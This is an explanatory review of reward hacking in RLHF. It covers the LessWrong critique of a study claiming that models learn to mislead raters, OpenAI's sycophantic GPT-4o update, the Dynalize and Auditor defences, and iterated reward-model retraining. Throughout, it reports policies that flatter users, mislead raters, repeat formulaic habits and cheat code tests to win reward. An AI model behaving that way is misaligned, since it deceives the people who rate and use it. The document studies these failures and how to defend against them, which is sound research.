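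### What the critics re-ran

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that faults in the training setup had produced much of the effect that paper reported. They had planned to extend the experiment and found the faults in its code.

During policy training, both reward models for the questions received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Without the passage, they could judge whether the argument was plausible but not whether it was true. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut its input to about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged that about 87 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A policy can still learn to argue well for a guess when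 it can't find the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers.

They write that the paper doesn't mention these limits. A table in its appendix does leave the passage out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so a reader could not have learned much from the omission.

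Chandna and colleagues then used the general reward model to train policies to answer the questions under three conditions. The new setup used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, prompted the policy to reason before answering, and gave the reward model a different prompt.

| Model and prompts | Passage | True accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Fell slightly while the reward rose |
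| New | Complete for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| New | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Stayed close to guessing |

The second run shows that the policy learned to answer correctly when both models had the information they needed. In the third run, the text was still missing but accuracy did not fall, so the change of model or prompts must have been enough to stop the fall. This complicates Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Flat accuracy also doesn't rule out Wen and colleagues' main finding that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same.

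Only human raters could have tested that finding, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiments. They also did not re-run the task-specific reward model, though they expect it to have the same problem. For the programming task, they made only small checks. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a cap on program length might have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

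Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said they had withheld the passage to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long source, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. They also said they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They still say the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics answer that in the earlier research that this design drew on, judges who couldn't see the whole passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

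The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in a sound setup. It matters less for the question of score gaps, because the raters had the whole passage and still approved many more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues themselves think the underlying risk is plausible. Their second run also suggests giving the reward model whatever a careful rater would need to judge the output, as a precaution.

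### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

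A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the update's training and tests. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

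Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone. OpenAI overruled the testers and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

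The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because the update had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI lists among the measures it uses in such tests. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user. After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

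OpenAI published no figures in either account, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Raters with more time, and answers already known

Since these hacks have high scores and high ratings, developers have to look for them among outputs that the usual raters approved. They could take 200 such outputs from the current policy and give them to more careful raters, who have more time, more expertise or better tools. Some of the outputs will have been rated highly by chance, so the careful raters will give lower ratings on average even if there is no hack. A second set of 200, chosen in the same way from outputs the policy produced before training, shows how large a drop to expect. If the careful raters mark down 8 of the earlier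 outputs and 30 of the current ones, the policy has probably learned to please the usual raters.

Where answers are known, developers can measure the false-positive rate directly. Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that a small sample can be enough. With 100 wrong answers from before training and 100 from after it, a rise from 47 to 70 per cent would be more than three times its standard error. The rate after training is less informative on its own, because raters approve some wrong answers from any model. This check is limited because RLHF is most useful for tasks without a known answer, and a policy may mislead raters on those tasks while doing well on questions that anyone can check.

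Experts can help on those tasks, but their unease has to be turned into labels. OpenAI's testers might have had more influence if they had compared answers from the old and new models without knowing which was which, then written down what was wrong with the worse answer. A recurring complaint can become a question for ordinary raters, such as whether the answer endorses the user's plan without giving a reason. Asking about a flaw can help raters notice it when they would otherwise miss it.

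Disagreement between groups can reveal a shared shortcut even when nobody knows the right answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time on the best of four Reddit summaries, and with the hired raters 46 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The hired raters may have been careless, or they may have shared a different standard. Developers can distinguish these explanations by checking how often the hired raters agree with one another. If that figure is also around 60 per cent, the raters are consistently applying a different standard from the researchers. If it is much lower, random rating noise may be enough to explain the difference. Someone still has to read the summaries on which the groups differ to decide which group is right.

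Once careful ratings exist, the hack shows up as a gap between the reward model's scores and the human ratings, and the developers can correct it, but the old labels will weaken the correction if they stay in the training data. Suppose the data contain 5,000 pairs of a copied summary and a paraphrase, and quick raters chose the copy in 4,400 of them. If the reward model can't otherwise tell the pairs apart, training with the Bradley–Terry loss will score the copy 2.0 points higher. Adding 500 careful pairs in which the paraphrase always wins reduces the lead only to 1.4 points, and eliminating it would take 3,800 such pairs. If the developers removed the old pairs, the 500 careful ones would be enough to make the model prefer the paraphrase.

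## A counselling reward model retrained on 15,000 corrective pairs

To test corrective pairs, developers have to retrain the reward model with them and then train a policy on it to see whether the policy hacks the new model too. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues did this for a counselling chatbot in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). The paper comes from Sword Health, a health-technology company, and several partners including the University of Lisbon. The policy hacked the retrained reward model as well. The researchers concluded that developers need a defence that adapts during policy training, and they propose one called Dynalize.

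### Replies that began with "Okay"

The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, generated the counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 30,000 preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. At each of 200 training steps, the policy generated 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and training made the replies with above-average scores more probable.

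Baldo and colleagues measured quality with *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also from Sword Health. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the policy plays the counsellor, and another language model scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on each of five criteria. The policy's average score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising. The fall is almost as large as the gap between the best and fifth-best of the 12 models that Pombal and colleagues tested, though they used longer conversations and a different judge.

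The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. Baldo and colleagues point out that one such reply does no harm and that the problem is the repetition. A reward model that scores single replies can't detect repetition across conversations. A very small preference for the word would be enough to spread it. Under the ideal policy objective with $\beta$ at 0.02, an advantage of 0.1 points multiplies the odds of an "Okay" reply by about 148, which raises its share from 1 per cent to 60. Nobody would notice a score gap of 0.1 points on a single reply, so developers would have to find this kind of hack by counting how often patterns recur across many outputs.

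### Twenty habits named by a language model

Dynalize automates that search. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, received 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations, along with their scores and which ones had scored above average for their conversation. Its prompt told it to look for flaws in the high-scoring replies that the reward model wrongly rewarded, and to describe each flaw so that a judge could check for it in a single reply. Baldo and colleagues kept a flaw only if GLM 5.2 cited examples from at least two conversations, and they removed duplicates in a second pass.

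GLM 5.2 listed 20 habits, including asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked. A smaller language model then checked replies for these habits. When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, over 90 per cent of its replies at the end of training showed at least one habit. The average was more than four per reply, almost triple the number at the start.

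The prompt given to GLM 5.2 may have shaped the list, because it included excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical patterns. The paper also doesn't report how much each habit raised the score. Developers could measure this by scoring the same reply with and without the habit, as Zhang and colleagues did for lists and bold text.

### How the corrective pairs were chosen

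Baldo and colleagues built the pairs from replies that the policy generated during training. In each pair, the preferred reply had to show none of the habits and score above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. The rejected reply came from the same conversation and showed at least one habit.

In one printed example, a person says that their irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay", recaps the person's week and lists three exercises. A policy trained with Dynalize asks what happened as the irritation built up. The corrective pairs are meant to teach the reward model to prefer replies like the second over replies like the first.

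This rule produced about 15,000 pairs, a third of the new training data, but it didn't require the original reward model to have ordered a pair wrongly. If the percentile refers to replies to the same conversation and the loser is a random one of them, the winner is at the 87.5th percentile on average, and only one loser in eight outscores it. About 1,900 of the pairs would then correct an error, and the reward model would already have ordered the rest correctly. The real number of corrections could be higher, since the habits tend to appear in high-scoring replies, but the paper doesn't give it. Pathmanathan and Huang avoided this problem by keeping only variations that their reward model had misordered.

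Choosing winners by the faulty reward model's score helps exclude replies that are free of the habits but poor in other ways. However, a winner may still score highly because of a habit that GLM 5.2 hasn't named, and the pair then trains the new reward model to prefer that habit.

After retraining, the reward model's test accuracy rose from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, or about one more correct pair in every 770. The extra data therefore did no obvious damage to ordinary accuracy. The researchers do not report comparing the two models on corrective pairs held back from training, so it is unclear whether the new model learned the corrections.

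### Whether the second hack was new

When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the new reward model, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. They describe the habits in this second experiment as mostly different from those on the first list, and conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

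The two lists don't clearly support this. GLM 5.2 named 15 habits the second time, and judging by their descriptions, about ten have a close counterpart among the original 20. Some examples:

| Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|
| Stacked multi-part questions | Stacked multi-part questions |
| Excessive reflective restatement before question | Excessive restatement before question |
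| Either/or option menu framing | Stacking multiple choice options in questions |
| Over-explaining technique rationale | Over-explaining clinical rationale |
| Over-specified behavioral instruction lists | Overly directive action prescription |
| None | Excessive brevity as false naturalness |
| None | Premature follow-up after activity assignment |

If the old habits came back, the corrections may have been too weak, and better-chosen pairs might work. But if new habits replaced the old ones, better pairs would only postpone the next hack. The lists don't show which happened, because they don't record how common each habit was, and mentioning stacked questions in the prompt may turn up some in any batch. Counting how often the original 20 habits appeared in the new policy's replies would have been more informative.

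The excessive brevity does look new, and the corrections may have caused it. Many of the original 20 descriptions list added length as a fault, so the preferred replies in the corrective pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. A reward model could have learned from these pairs to score short replies higher. GLM 5.2's examples of the new habit are "Night." and "Talk soon."

Baldo and colleagues plot the second rise and fall but don't state the scores or say whether the decline came later than in the first run. Even a delay would be useful, and it was the main benefit of Bukharin and colleagues' corrective pairs. Bukharin and colleagues got their best results with only about 1,000 pairs, whereas Baldo and colleagues report results for a single set of 15,000. Their result is weak evidence that retraining can't work, because it comes from one retraining on one task, in a paper that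 proposes a rival method.

### Language models in place of psychologists

No psychologist rated the policy's replies for this experiment. GLM 5.2 named the habits, played the patients in the benchmark and judged the conversations. To check that the results didn't depend on this judge, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations. With Kimi-K3 as judge, the policy's score fell from a peak of 3.85 to 3.54, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it fell from 3.90 to 3.36. The decline is therefore not specific to GLM 5.2's ratings, although language models may share preferences that psychologists lack.

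Pombal and colleagues compared their benchmark's ratings with those of four psychologists, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Kendall's tau, on which 1 means identical rankings, was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average. Between pairs of psychologists it ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But this test compared conversations by three different chatbots, so it doesn't show that a judge can detect when one policy has started to exploit a reward model.

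The psychologists found that the simulated patients shared personal matters quickly and accepted suggestions too easily, which may also hide some of the harm. The benchmark leaves out imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations.

New expert ratings would help, but the experts might disagree about what a good reply is. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists whose ratings of chatbot responses differed widely, and found three coherent approaches. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Still, psychologists could compare replies from the best and last checkpoints without knowing which was which. If they preferred the earlier checkpoint in 60 per cent of 200 independent comparisons, the result would be nearly three standard errors from an even split.

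### Subtracting penalties during training

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and lowers the reward of replies that show a named habit:

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda\, n$$

- $r$ is the reward model's score for the reply.
- $n$ is the number of habits that the judge finds in the reply, counting only those with an active penalty at that step of training.
- $\lambda$ is the size of each penalty, which Baldo and colleagues set to 0.5.

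If a reply scores 1.4 but has two of the habits, its reward falls to 0.4, so training now favours a reply that scores 1.0 and has none. GLM 5.2 can add one penalty every five steps, and the system drops a penalty when no sampled reply triggers it. The "Okay" openings also spread under Dynalize until a penalty that covered them took effect.

The table compares MindEval scores with and without penalties. The columns marked "end" average the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

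| Criterion | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

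About half of the improvement at the end of training comes from AI-specific communication, a criterion under which repetitive and formulaic replies score lower. The penalties target much the same faults, so this gain is unsurprising. On the other four criteria, the penalised policy ends only about 0.1 points above the best checkpoint of the policy trained without penalties. A developer who trained without penalties and stopped at the best checkpoint would therefore lose little on those four, but would need a trustworthy benchmark to identify that checkpoint.

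The method also worked for short stories, with a different reward model and benchmark. With training on the reward model alone, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The paper reports one training run for each condition.

A penalty of 0.5 is large compared with what the habits seem to earn. The counselling policy trained without penalties had at least two more habits per reply than the penalised one, yet its average score was only 0.08 higher. The large penalty is effective, but a good reply that the judge flags by mistake also loses half a point. Penalties can also overlap. Five of the 20 concern explanations of why a technique works or why a symptom matters, so a reply with one such explanation could lose a point or more if several were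 active at once.

Policies can also adapt to the wording of a penalty. One printed reply from the penalised policy opens with "Got it.", which serves much the same purpose as "Okay". The method also can't prevent a hack from starting, because GLM 5.2 can identify a habit only after seeing it in several replies.

### Withholding reward from suspected exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a paper from February 2026, also leave the reward model unchanged. They first train a policy called the Hacker to earn high scores while avoiding detection. Alongside it they train the Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. Ordinary policy training then uses the reward

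$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$, set to 2 or 3, controls the severity. In one test, genuine responses and exploits had almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, a response with the genuine averages would keep a reward of 0.72, while one with the exploits' averages would keep 0.04.

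The paper includes a comparison that Baldo and colleagues lack. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, so retraining and gating both drew on the same exploits. These are the results for policies based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
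| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed 73 per cent of the increase in sycophancy, 79 per cent of the increase in length and 46 per cent of the increase in cheating. Gating did better on all three and kept the policy more helpful in the sycophancy test (78.6 against 70.4). Retraining clearly reduced hacking here, where the researchers knew which exploit to look for and measured it directly, whereas the counselling experiment measured overall quality and its policy could fail in any way.

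Beigi and colleagues say gating works better because it monitors continuously, while retraining is a one-time fix. But they freeze the Auditor before ordinary policy training begins, so it can't learn about new exploits either. More likely, the activations contain information that the score leaves out, or repeated training against the Hacker made the Auditor harder to fool.

The Auditor reportedly misclassified between 4 and 9 per cent of responses, but that may be optimistic. In another evaluation, it rated a random genuine response above a random exploit 82 per cent of the time on average. With error rates as low as those reported, that figure would have to be at least 85 per cent, so the reported rates probably come from an easier set of responses.

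Multiplying the score can raise an exploit's reward, a problem that subtraction avoids. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so many scores may be negative. If an exploit scores −2 and the Auditor's estimate is 0.2, the gated reward rises to −0.08. Developers would have to put the scores on a positive scale first. The Auditor also requires access to the reward model's activations, while Dynalize requires only its scores. Dynalize's penalties are written in plain language, so a psychologist could read the list and delete any that punish good practice, whereas the Auditor gives only a probability.

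### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Neither method removes the reward model's errors, so they matter again whenever someone uses the model without the penalties or the gate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five published reward models for known biases. Four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark, and the fifth was an older DeBERTa-based model.

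A test for length bias measured how often each model scored a correct answer to a maths problem above an incorrect one, first with correct answers of about 170 words and then with versions padded to about 480. The older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The same kind of overcorrection may have produced the very short counselling replies.

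The models also penalised doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 23.7 and 63.3 per cent of the time. The older model did worst, so newer training may have helped, but one of the four strong models still reached 58.3 per cent.

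They could reduce some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's activations over long correct answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the directions for length and doubt reduced both biases, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one point. For the length correction, it fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right. Corrective pairs for sycophancy would therefore need to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, or the reward model could learn to penalise agreement itself.

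## Retraining the reward model over several rounds

Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model only once, so their experiment couldn't show whether further rounds would have reduced the hacking. Chatbot developers usually retrain more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward model. Anthropic published an early account of this practice in 2022.

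### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to it and chose the more helpful of two replies at every turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the chatbot and chose the more harmful reply.

The reward models were least reliable among high-scoring replies. In one test, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, then trained a policy on one of them and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Reward models also predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both replies had high scores. The researchers give three reasons: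 the training data contained few such replies, good replies are harder to tell apart, and their scores are closer together. Of these problems, new data can fix only the shortage of examples.

This shortage led an early version of the chatbot to recommend therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the data had many bad replies to sensitive messages but few very good ones. The policy had already pushed its harmlessness score to the top of the range that the data covered.

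To fill in the top of the range, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons on replies from better and better models.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chatbot | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial chatbot, with a reward model choosing the best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

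In each weekly round they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then trained a new policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so they put several versions of the policy in front of the crowdworkers at once.

The crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policy to one trained without the weekly data. But the final policy also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons on the initial chatbot and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. The crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

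The amount of data can't explain this result. However, a third of the mixture came from choosing the best of several replies, so the weekly rounds may explain only part of it. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better whichever model wrote the replies. The weekly rounds included no harmlessness comparisons, so they didn't test the remedy on the therapy problem. The researchers reduced that problem by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training.

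The final reward model still predicted larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers judged conversations that the competing policies had written turn by turn, while the reward model had scored single replies added to conversations written by other models. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, the discrepancy shrank but did not disappear.

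### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) asked whether repeated rounds of retraining remove overoptimisation or only postpone it. They replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The reward models trained on its labels had 70 million parameters or, in some runs, 160 million, and the policy had 410 million.

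Each round began with the latest policy writing two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold reward model labelled the better answer, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained on that reward model for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated almost every version eight times with different random seeds. They compared several options for each of three design choices:

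| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data for the new reward model | The latest 1,000 pairs; a sample of the same size from all rounds; all pairs so far |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the average score of all reward models so far; their lowest score; one model with their averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy; the previous round's final policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters |

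Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the trained reward model and the gold reward model. If the trained model's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores stalled or fell, that was evidence of overoptimisation.

Averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so they also compared the whole distributions of scores. They standardised both sets of scores and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

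$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

- $a$ and $a'$ are the trained reward model's scores for two random answers.
- $b$ and $b'$ are gold scores for two random answers.
- $k$ measures similarity, and is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for very different ones.

The MMD is zero when the two distributions are identical, even if different answers got the high scores. If one reward model scores two answers at +1 and −1 and the other scores them at −1 and +1, the distributions match although the models disagree completely. The MMD can therefore show that a reward model is drifting, but not which labels to correct.

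### Why keeping all the data worked best

All three ways of handling the data gave better results than the first round. When the first-round policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from the original, its gold score collapsed and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences with all three methods.

Keeping all the pairs gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues write in their summary that it "dramatically outperforms other approaches", but in their detailed results they write that the other two ways of handling the data "do not quite match" it. The gap is largest with a version that also continued training the previous round's policy.

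The advantage probably comes mostly from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the pairs had 4,000 of them, while the other two had 1,000 each. The model trained on a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the one trained on the latest pairs, so variety added little without extra data. Training on 1,000 pairs from the fourth round produced a better policy than training on 1,000 from the first, so fresh answers also helped. The experiment lacks a control in which the original policy supplies all 4,000 pairs at once. Such a control would show how much fresh answers add when there is plenty of data.

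Old pairs also matter because a policy that restarts from the original model begins by writing answers like those in the first round. A reward model trained only on the latest answers may misjudge these early ones, and the policy could then return to a hack that an earlier round had corrected. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) found, over two rounds, that mixing old and new pairs produced better policies than using either kind alone.

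All three options require the same number of labels, so discarding old pairs saves only computing time. Human labels are expensive, so that saving doesn't justify discarding them unless the earlier raters used a shortcut, as the ones who rewarded copied summaries did. Pairs from such raters would weaken every later correction.

Combining the reward models was less effective than combining their data. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, no combination clearly beat the latest model alone, probably because old reward models keep their errors. If the first reward model scores a hack 3 points too high and the next three score it correctly, the average is still 0.75 points too high. Taking the lowest score removes this error, but it also gives a good answer too low a score if any one model underrates it. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the average and the lowest score both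 did much better and came close to the results from keeping all the data, perhaps because larger reward models make fewer errors of either kind.

### Where the policy restarts

Restarting every round from the original policy was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new data.

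Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A policy learns only from answers it produces, and the hacked policy rarely produces sound ones, even though the corrected reward model may score them much higher. In the simplified analysis by Shang and colleagues, an answer gains probability at a rate proportional to the probability it already has. If the original policy gives a sound answer 10 per cent of the time and the hacked policy gives it 0.01 per cent of the time, the same reward advantage raises the answer's probability 1,000 times more slowly in the hacked policy at first.

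Restarting removes the hack along with everything else the policy has learned. Improvements carry over only through the reward model, and the policy has to relearn them within each round's 6,000 steps. This makes restarting less flexible, since a policy that needed 20,000 steps to learn a difficult skill would never learn it, however many rounds the developers ran.

Blending the starting and final parameters is a compromise. Its results improved steadily with each round but remained worse than those from restarting, and it could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly. It worked much better with the larger reward models. Wolf and colleagues suggest it might match or outperform restarting after more than four rounds.

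### Why the gains shrank and some overoptimisation remained

For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. One possible explanation is that later rounds add proportionally less data. When developers keep all the pairs, the second round doubles the data, the third adds 50 per cent and the fourth adds 33 per cent. Each round also leaves fewer errors for the next one to correct, and the early rounds probably correct the errors that earn the policy the most reward.

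Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar slowdown from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy moves a total distance $d$, divided equally among $k$ rounds, and retraining restores the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each time. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

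The benefit of using $k$ rounds instead of one is therefore $\beta d \log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third adds $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, an approach that failed for Wolf and colleagues, probably because they trained their policies past the peak in every round. If each round continued until the gold score returned to zero, four rounds would achieve nothing. Continuing from the previous policy might work if developers stopped each round near its peak, which is why Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping.

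A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every combination of choices. One reason is that the reward model's newest data always come from the previous policy, and the current policy can move beyond them. The MMD fits this explanation, because it fell while the policy's answers were becoming more like those in the reward model's training data and rose again once the policy had moved further. Retraining also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged in Gao and colleagues' formula, so the effect of random noise in the scores remains.

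The reward models may also have been too small to learn everything the gold reward model rewarded, since the gold model had 100 times as many parameters as the smaller ones. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) found that a reward model with too little capacity can make repeated training go wrong even when the labels are accurate. In the paper's simulation, a small neural network kept learning from the true quality of the policy's 50 most recent outputs. The policy at first approached the best possible output but then drifted away. Larger networks could greatly reduce the problem.

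Their remedy is to penalise outputs that the reward model seems to overscore. The simplest version estimates this from the change between two successive reward models:

$$r_t(x,y) - r_{t-1}(x,y)$$

If an output's score falls after retraining, the old score was probably too high, and the new one may still be. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a correction based on this idea, adapted for preference pairs, had a small advantage over ordinary repeated training, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Calculating the change in score takes very little computation, so developers could also use it to choose outputs for human raters. This method of selection would miss any hack unlike the outputs people had already labelled, because retraining would barely change its score.

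### Adding noisy raters and selected outputs

Wolf and colleagues' labels, like those of Gao and colleagues, had no rating noise, and the gold reward model's biases could not show up as hacks. Bai and colleagues' human crowdworkers, by contrast, agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. More rounds of labels from the same people would train the same preference into the reward model again, as happened with the copied summaries.

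The experiment also didn't select answers for large score gaps. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that repeated training usually relies on whatever the policy produces. Selecting for large gaps could find hacks faster, but it would also collect rating errors in every round.

These errors could build up. In the earlier constructed case, one round of retraining on reused ratings turned the raters' dislike of lists into a reward model bias of about 0.2 points. If the reward model's other errors stay the same size, the bias grows to about 0.3 points after two rounds, 0.4 after three and nearly 0.5 after four. The reward model's scores for lists also agree more closely with the raters' after each round, so the developers would probably think that retraining was working.

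Researchers could test this by adding simulated raters to Wolf and colleagues' set-up and keeping the gold reward model as the measure of true quality. They would compare random selection with selection by score gap, using three kinds of ratings for each:

- exact gold scores;
- gold scores with random errors, as large as those of real raters;
- gold scores with the same random errors and a fixed penalty for lists.

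All six conditions would keep every earlier label, restart from the original policy and use the same number of ratings, including those collected to find gaps. Selected outputs would get fresh ratings before retraining. After each round, the researchers would compare gold scores at the same KL divergence and count how often the policy wrote lists. Wolf and colleagues needed about 53 hours on one GPU for each four-round run and its evaluation, so eight runs of each condition would take about 2,500 GPU-hours.

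If selecting by gap helped when scores were exact but not when they contained random errors, developers would need more ratings per selected output. If it failed only when raters penalised lists, they would need different raters or a correction for the format.

Simulated raters make only the errors that researchers program into them, so a smaller test with people should follow. Comparing two ways of selecting outputs, with three runs of each and four rounds of 1,000 ratings per run, would take 24,000 ratings. Different raters, who have more time for each output, should then judge the final policies.
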